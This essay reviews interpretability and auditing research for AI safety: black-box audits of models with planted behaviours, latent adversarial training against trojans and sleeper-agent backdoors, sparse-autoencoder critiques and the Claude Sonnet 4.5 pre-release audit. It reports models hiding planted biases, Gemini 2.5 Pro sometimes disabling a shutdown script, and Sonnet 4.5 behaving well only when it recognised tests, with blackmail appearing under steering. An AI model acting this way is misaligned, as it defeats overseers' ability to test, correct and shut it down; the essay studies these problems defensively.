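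The success of black-box audits may also depend on how readily a model reveals its hidden behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical language models with planted biases about race, gender or age. The more readily a model stated its bias, the more often the black-box audit found it (a correlation of 0.79). This fits the poor results on the hardest *AuditBench* models, and it means that black-box tools might not keep their lead on models that conceal their behaviour better.

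*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested a much stronger investigator, Claude Opus 4.8, on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, a model made a coding error, apparently because two parameters had misleading names. If so, renaming them should prevent the error. Opus read the transcript and predicted whether such a change to the prompt would alter the behaviour, and the researchers checked by running the changed prompt. Some copies of Opus also had an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written explanations. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone.

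The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but Opus already had both in the transcript. They almost never indicated that the first caused the second. This is a different task from *AuditBench*, and an engineer could check for causation by running the changed prompt. Still, the result suggests that a stronger investigator isn't enough to make these tools useful.

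In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) modified the autoencoders in ways that improved results on their auditing tests and reduced false claims. They also found that longer training could worsen some auditing results, so a developer who watched only the training score could end up with a less useful tool.

### Training against internal disturbances

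Latent adversarial training is meant to remove a hidden behaviour without anyone having to find it first. In ordinary adversarial training, developers look for small changes to an input that make a model fail, then train the model to behave well despite them. This doesn't help if nobody can find the input that triggers the failure. The latent version changes the activations inside the network instead of the input.

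Call the first part of the network *f* and the rest *g*. The first part turns an input *x* into activations, and the second turns those activations into an output. The loss *L* measures how far that output is from the desired one, *y*. Casper and his co-authors gave the method this form in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \leq \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

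For each training example *i*, the inner step (the "max") searches for the disturbance δ within the size limit ε that most increases the loss. The outer step (the "min") adjusts the network's weights θ to keep the loss low despite that disturbance. Training alternates between the two.

In the RSA-2048 example, a disturbance might trigger the misbehaviour without the factors, because the model must have some internal mechanism for it. In *EIS VIII*, Casper compared disturbing the model in this way to giving it "synthetic hallucinations".

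In the experiment he proposed in EIS XI, the inner step would push the model's activations to make it say the forbidden phrases, and the outer step would train it not to say them. He and his co-authors instead tested the method on trojans in their 2024 paper, and listed a similar experiment, with harmful phrases, as future work.

They planted eight trojans in an image classifier, then continued training it on pictures without planted faults. They measured how well each method removed the trojans while preserving normal accuracy. On this measure, latent training improved on ordinary adversarial training by 68% for trojans triggered by a pasted patch, but by only 1.5% for those triggered by natural objects. The second figure may matter more, because Casper and his colleagues had suggested in their image benchmark that natural triggers might be the most realistic.

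The researchers trained Llama-2-7b-chat to answer eight keywords with nonsense, then tried to remove these trojans using two different sets of training text. Latent adversarial training worked better with one set, and ordinary adversarial training worked better with the other. With some settings, both methods made a trojan more entrenched.

A second paper, which Casper co-supervised, had clearer success. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed the inner step to push the model towards a particular kind of bad output, instead of just away from the right one. They tested this on five language models that gave harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared. They trained the models without the keywords, using a general collection of harmful text in place of the hidden responses.

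A standard method that trains a model to prefer harmless answers did little by itself, but adding latent training worked on all five models. For one of them, a scoring model rated the safety of answers when the keyword was present. The average score rose from −10.1 to −4.3 with the standard method alone and to 2.5 with the combination. Adding latent training lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point.

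The researchers suggested that they had a solution to the "sleeper agent" problem. The name comes from a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, who built a model that misbehaved when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and found that adversarial training could strengthen the fault. The suggestion goes further than the evidence, because the five models had fixed keywords as triggers, all the models in the paper had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the researchers knew roughly what bad behaviour to train against. In a talk shortly before publication, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper said more cautiously that they could remove trojans "fairly successfully". Later research on the method includes *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), which concerns how a model internally represents refusing a request, not whether the method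 can remove deception.

### How far deception resembles a trojan

These experiments are relevant to deceptive alignment only if it resembles a trojan. In *EIS VIII*, Casper argued that it does. Researchers usually define a deceptively aligned model as one that has a lasting goal, understands that training could change that goal, and behaves well to prevent this. Casper thought the model's reasons mattered less to an engineer who already has a faulty model. He argued that with both deceptive alignment and trojans, a trigger that is hard to find during development sets off bad behaviour, and the model probably has a good deal of internal machinery for that behaviour.

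*Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) also uses the comparison, motivating theoretical work on trojans with the worry that a model might detect whether it is in training and behave accordingly.

Casper had acknowledged that people usually plant trojans by tampering with training data, which can leave traces that natural deception would not. Charlie Steiner took this further in the comments, arguing that some trojan detectors work because a planted trigger produces unusual activations, whereas deception would come from the model's normal reasoning. He also pointed out that someone looking for a trojan in a classifier can start from the wrong label the trojan produces, while someone looking for deception first has to know what deception looks like. And a deceptive model might always act to impress people, which would be helpful in some situations and harmful in others,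 rather than switch suddenly from good behaviour to bad.

In an earlier comment, Casper asked for a case of deception "quite unlike a trojan". He accepted Steiner's last point as a difference between the two and added it to the post, along with a suggestion that researchers study trojans with subtler effects. He also agreed that knowing what deception looks like might be the most important part of the problem, but saw it as largely separate from diagnosing a model.

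*AuditBench* partly provides the subtler tests Casper suggested. One of its models becomes steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and another encourages users to become emotionally attached to it. Neither behaviour needs a secret keyword to trigger it. But the researchers planted both, so the benchmark doesn't address Steiner's point about deception that arises from normal reasoning.

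Steiner's question about what deception looks like is also a problem for latent adversarial training. The 2024 researchers could push their models towards harmful answers because they had examples of harmful text. It is much less clear what examples they would use for a model whose individual answers all look helpful.

Steiner also doubted that anyone should repair a deceptive model. He would rather find out why it had become deceptive and train a new one, since a model with one such fault probably has others. Casper agreed. He had proposed latent adversarial training as a way to prevent deception during training, but in both 2024 papers the researchers used it on trojans already in the models, which is closer to the repair Steiner warned against.

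## Use on real systems, and ties with academic research

Engineers who check a commercial model don't know in advance what they should find, unlike researchers who planted a behaviour in a model themselves. Casper had a chance to judge interpretability work on a commercial model in May 2024, when Anthropic was about to publish a paper on SAEs in Claude 3 Sonnet. He wrote down ten predictions about what the paper would contain and scored them in EIS XIII, the first of three posts he added to *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* after its planned end.

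### Ten predictions

A question on a forecasting site, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, gives the predictions in Casper's own words. He was confident about three kinds of experiment that researchers had done before:

- People would look at the inputs that activate a feature and judge whether they had something in common (99%).
- The researchers would pick features that looked interpretable, turn them up or down and watch how the model's behaviour changed (95%).
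- They would give a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task (80%).

He gave the other seven between 5% and 25%. Several of these would have required SAEs to beat another method at a practical task. He gave 25% to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that appeared in the SAE's training data, and 5% to fixing one that didn't.

By Casper's count the paper did the first three things and none of the others. He gave it 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and −*p* for each thing it didn't do, where *p* was his probability. The total is the number of successes minus the sum of the probabilities:

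$$3 - (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

Casper's forecasts implied an average of 3.74 successes, and he concluded that the paper had underperformed. The score only weakly supports this, because the number of successes has to be a whole number and each of the ten outcomes was the one he had thought more likely. If the outcomes were independent, this combination of outcomes was the most probable one under his forecasts, with a chance of about 25%.

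Casper's main complaint, which doesn't depend on the score, was that Anthropic had not shown that SAEs could compete with other tools on a practical task. The best-known demonstration, which *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) also mentions, was a chatbot that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers after researchers turned up one feature. Casper thought such edits were chosen "under a streetlight", because the researchers had first looked for features that were easy to interpret. He wanted them to start from a fixed list of edits, such as one from an earlier model-editing paper, and compare SAEs with fine-tuning and other methods. He admitted that a fair comparison would be hard, since an SAE needs a lot of computing power before anyone can use it to make an edit.

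Casper also began to suspect that Anthropic's approach was "safety washing", serving the company's reputation more than practical safety. He objected to the paper's sweeping claims, its lack of peer review and the publicity around it, which included a New York Times article on the same day. He thought such publicity had contributed to a policy memo stating that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem.

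Commenters defended Anthropic. One pointed out that the memo came from the venture capital firm a16z, and that Anthropic's researchers had been clear that interpretability was far from solved. Casper largely accepted this, but thought that phrases such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" encouraged the misunderstanding. Another commenter argued that somebody had to find out whether the technique worked on large models, and that independent researchers couldn't run that experiment. Casper's evidence shows that the publicity exceeded the practical results, but it is weak evidence of the researchers' motives.

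### Five tiers of rigour

Casper was more hopeful later in 2024, when he wrote EIS XIV. He divided safety-oriented interpretability research into five tiers:

1. "Pontification": researchers assert an interpretation without testing it.
2. Basic science: they use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and it comes true.
3. Streetlight or toy demonstrations: they do a useful type of task, but on a toy problem or a hand-picked example.
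4. Useful engineering: they do a useful task at least as well as other methods can.
5. Net safety benefit: the tool does more to reduce risk than to advance capabilities.

Casper put most of the good recent work in the third tier. In one example, Marks and colleagues removed a gender bias from a small language model without labelled data that separated gender from what the model was supposed to predict, which is closer to real debugging. In another, researchers found a way to control whether a model refuses requests. Yu and colleagues then used this finding for adversarial training, but did no better than latent adversarial training.

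Casper thought one piece of work, by Schut and colleagues, had barely reached the fourth tier. In 2023 they found chess concepts inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess-playing system, and taught them to skilled players, who improved. The result is useful and might have been hard to get another way, but the work differs from the debugging Casper had in mind in 2023 because its aim was to learn from a network that already played well.

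Nothing had reached the fifth tier, which restates a premise of EIS XI. Casper now wondered whether he should have worried less about mechanistic interpretability failing and more about what would happen if it succeeded. He expected it to favour defenders, since removing a capability should be easier than adding one. But he had little confidence that the leading AI companies would use it only for good, and he thought outsiders would find it hard to check whether they did.

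Casper still expected practical success soon. Neel Nanda had posted a forecasting market on whether SAEs, or similar methods, would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. It stood at 63%, which Casper found surprisingly low. He also made eight predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, all of which required SAEs to compete with suitable baselines. He gave a 60% chance to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that appeared in the SAE's training data, and 10–20% to each of the other seven, for a total of 1.65 expected successes.

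Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that his team would probably publish any one of these results on its own as soon as they had it. He added that the next paper might also report negative results or have nothing to do with practical uses. He therefore thought the expected number of these results in the next paper should be well below one, and advised Casper to predict what would happen by a certain date. Casper defended his total but promised not to complain much if the next paper did only one thing really well.

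The Manifold question was whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of Casper's original ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. The question's creator presumed that they had not, invited objections and resolved it as "no". This outcome is weak evidence about whether SAEs are useful, because achieving eight of the ten items was very demanding and a single competitive result would have met Casper's standard.

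### A practical test of SAEs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran the kind of comparison Casper had been asking for. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to detect prompts that ask for something harmful, including those with a "jailbreak" (text meant to get around a model's safety training).

They compared probes that could use only one or a few SAE features with a baseline linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

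The training set for the probes had about 4,000 prompts. The test set had 3,850 others, which came from different collections and included new jailbreaks. Some prompts only looked harmful. For example, a prompt might contain a dangerous request but only ask the model to find synonyms for the words in that request.

The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using the best single SAE feature did worse. Probes using several features were almost perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped, but the SAE probes still did worse than the linear probe.

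The SAEs did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison. The linear probe might otherwise have relied on them, so the test was slightly unfair to SAEs. But the team thought it could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) also found that simple baselines could match SAE probes. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both. The DeepMind team thought its own result was too weak to justify changing direction by itself, but other researchers had reported failures when using SAEs to steer models and to make them forget information. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority but keep SAEs as a tool for investigating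 mysterious failures.

Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the 2025 auditing game, disagreed about what the experiment tested. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, because a classifier that relies on fewer concepts isn't guaranteed to improve. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for instance by making a classifier ignore those related to gender. He and his colleagues had removed gender bias this way, a result that Casper praised.

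That example had since become somewhat less convincing, because researchers had found that simply deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks acknowledged that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still believed that interpretability could help where no available data separates a good reason for an answer from a bad one. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it still counts against SAEs if linear probes can do this and SAEs can't.

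By Casper's standard, the reply is right about this task, but Marks's argument is a reason to choose the next task more carefully. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* recommends problems that researchers can't define by a model's inputs and outputs alone, where ordinary training is less useful. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* makes a different distinction, recommending SAEs for finding concepts that nobody was looking for and other methods for acting on known ones.

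### Google DeepMind changes course

Nanda and his colleagues at DeepMind announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They had given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as their main aim, partly because its progress had disappointed them. They would instead work on problems they expected to matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and measure progress with proxy tasks.

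Researchers derive a proxy task from a larger goal. For example, if they want to stop models from behaving differently when tested, they can look for a current model that does this and try to suppress the behaviour. The team regretted not working this way in 2024, when it judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations with few active features. Better scores on that measure had not shown the team what SAEs were good for.

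Proxy tasks serve much the same purpose as the practical benchmarks in EIS XI, and DeepMind's advice to try the simplest methods first resembles Casper's parable about Alice and Bob. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. The researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

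Casper and DeepMind both accept exploratory work within limits. Casper didn't want it to dominate the field, while DeepMind suggests exploring for about two weeks and then looking for a task that can confirm the findings. Both also distrust toy problems. DeepMind warns that even models with planted behaviours can have quirks that real models lack, though it still considers such models useful for well-chosen tasks, including auditing games.

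Casper recommended combining tools, but DeepMind warns that each added layer of complexity brings more settings to adjust and more room for bugs. The team also saw no sign that methods for building interpretable networks would become efficient enough for the most advanced models. Casper wanted to automate the translation of networks into programs, while DeepMind regards ambitious reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work and thinks researchers should judge it by its results on practical tasks.

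The method in the DeepMind post closest to latent adversarial training controls what a model learns during fine-tuning. Researchers remove the activations associated with an unwanted concept during fine-tuning so that the model doesn't learn to rely on that concept. Like Casper's method, this changes the model's internal activations during training, but the researchers choose what to remove instead of searching for the worst possible disturbance.

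DeepMind's post lists Casper among nine people who "articulated these points before we did and influenced our thinking". The list also includes Marks and Ryan Greenblatt, who had disagreed with Casper in the comments on EIS I. The acknowledgement is direct evidence that Casper influenced the team, but it names people and not particular posts, so it doesn't show that EIS XI itself changed the team's plans.

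### Curiosity and gamed tasks

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and that a requirement to produce useful results within ten years would have made this even harder.

DeepMind's researchers had anticipated the objection and conceded that it might be right. They disagreed about how much undirected work the field needs, but thought the field already had too much because many researchers find such work the most appealing. Their two-week limit is meant to prompt researchers to decide whether to continue, and they would allow longer for work such as designing new kinds of networks.

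The DeepMind team's leading example gives Ngo some support. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic began by wondering what would happen if they made the model believe it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to find by chance. This is plausible, but it also means that the best example of the recommended method's benefits did not come from using that method.

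Proxy tasks can also mislead. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only works when a model writes "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every carefully planned deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways that success on a task could fail to reflect progress on the real goal, and to replace the task when that happens. Sheshadri and colleagues ran into this problem with the proxy task they used for *AuditBench*.

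*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both sides of this debate miss something, but credits the pragmatic side with grounding research in models' actual behaviour.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The Sonnet 4.5 audit is also the clearest case of researchers using a model's internals to find a problem in a real system. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests before releasing the model and measured a misalignment rate of 0%. But Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

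Lindsey's team used a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept. Researchers can make one by running two contrasting prompts, such as one that resembles a test and one that doesn't, and taking the difference between the resulting activations. Subtracting this vector while the model runs should make it less likely to treat the situation as a test. When the team did this, the measured misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%.

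The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it, although DeepMind's team had expected them to make this kind of steering easier. Black-box alternatives were also hard to find. Developers could try to write more realistic tests, but the model could recognise text written by a language model, which ruled out most easy ways of producing them. A very simple white-box tool therefore did a practical job that black-box methods would have struggled with.

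The steering could have caused some of the bad behaviour behind the 8% figure, because the vector might have contained something related to misalignment as well as test awareness. The DeepMind researchers didn't think this had happened, but they called it an important possibility to check. The result also depends on the choice of vector, since several others stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested without making it attempt blackmail more often. And DeepMind considers today's alignment tests contrived, so 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in normal use.

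Casper had hoped for published red teaming of deployed systems, but here Anthropic's own staff audited a model before release. The audit shows that the tools can help on a real system, but not that independent auditors could do the same work without the same access.

DeepMind researchers similarly used their inside access to search the transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning for strange behaviour. They found some awareness of being tested and signs of something like frustration ("My trust in reality is fading"). The safety report for Gemini 3 Pro briefly discusses this work. The work was black-box, since the researchers were reading text, but few people outside the company could have seen the transcripts.

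### Closer ties with universities

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a large review, is evidence against the isolation that Casper described in 2023. Its co-authors came from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, non-profit groups such as EleutherAI, and universities including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. They included Casper and Nanda, as well as Stefan Heimersheim, who had helped solve Casper's two puzzles, and Jessica Rumbelow, who had entered his competition.

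Sharkey and colleagues published the review in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, in September 2025, so Anthropic researchers, including Lindsey, took part in the kind of outside review that Casper had accused the company of avoiding. A joint list of open problems is only a modest sign of closer ties, because it doesn't show that the co-authors use one another's methods. The SAE study by Kantamneni and colleagues is better evidence of closer ties, because DeepMind researchers worked on it with Max Tegmark of MIT and they presented it at a major academic conference.

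Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, made a case to Casper for the practical value of interpretability. He suggested that representation fine-tuning might belong in the fourth of Casper's five tiers. The method adapts a model to a task by training small changes to its activations instead of its weights. It grew out of experiments in which researchers swap activations between inputs to test how a network works. Casper found the argument useful but not quite convincing, because interpretability had inspired the method but had not supplied any specific discovery about how a model works. Potts and Casper are both among the nine people DeepMind listed as influences on its change of course.

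The difference in vocabulary also seems to matter less than it did. A DeepMind researcher commenting on the negative SAE results described SAEs as another unsupervised learning technique, like the clustering methods statisticians have long used. But another commenter in the same discussion said they had never understood the SAE literature, which came after their own work in 2019 and 2020 on related methods for medical uses. Casper had made the same complaint about disentanglement.

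Much of the discussion still takes place outside academic publishing. DeepMind released its negative results as a forum post because the team didn't think they were suitable for a paper, and it announced its change of direction the same way. Forum posts let critics such as Marks and Ngo respond quickly and in public, but they don't go through formal review.

Access to models now separates the two groups more than terminology does. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that they have advantages in computing power, training data and access to the most advanced models, but they argue that outsiders can still follow their approach because simple methods usually need less computing power. That helps with openly released models, but an outside researcher can't subtract a steering vector from a model's activations if the developer keeps them private.
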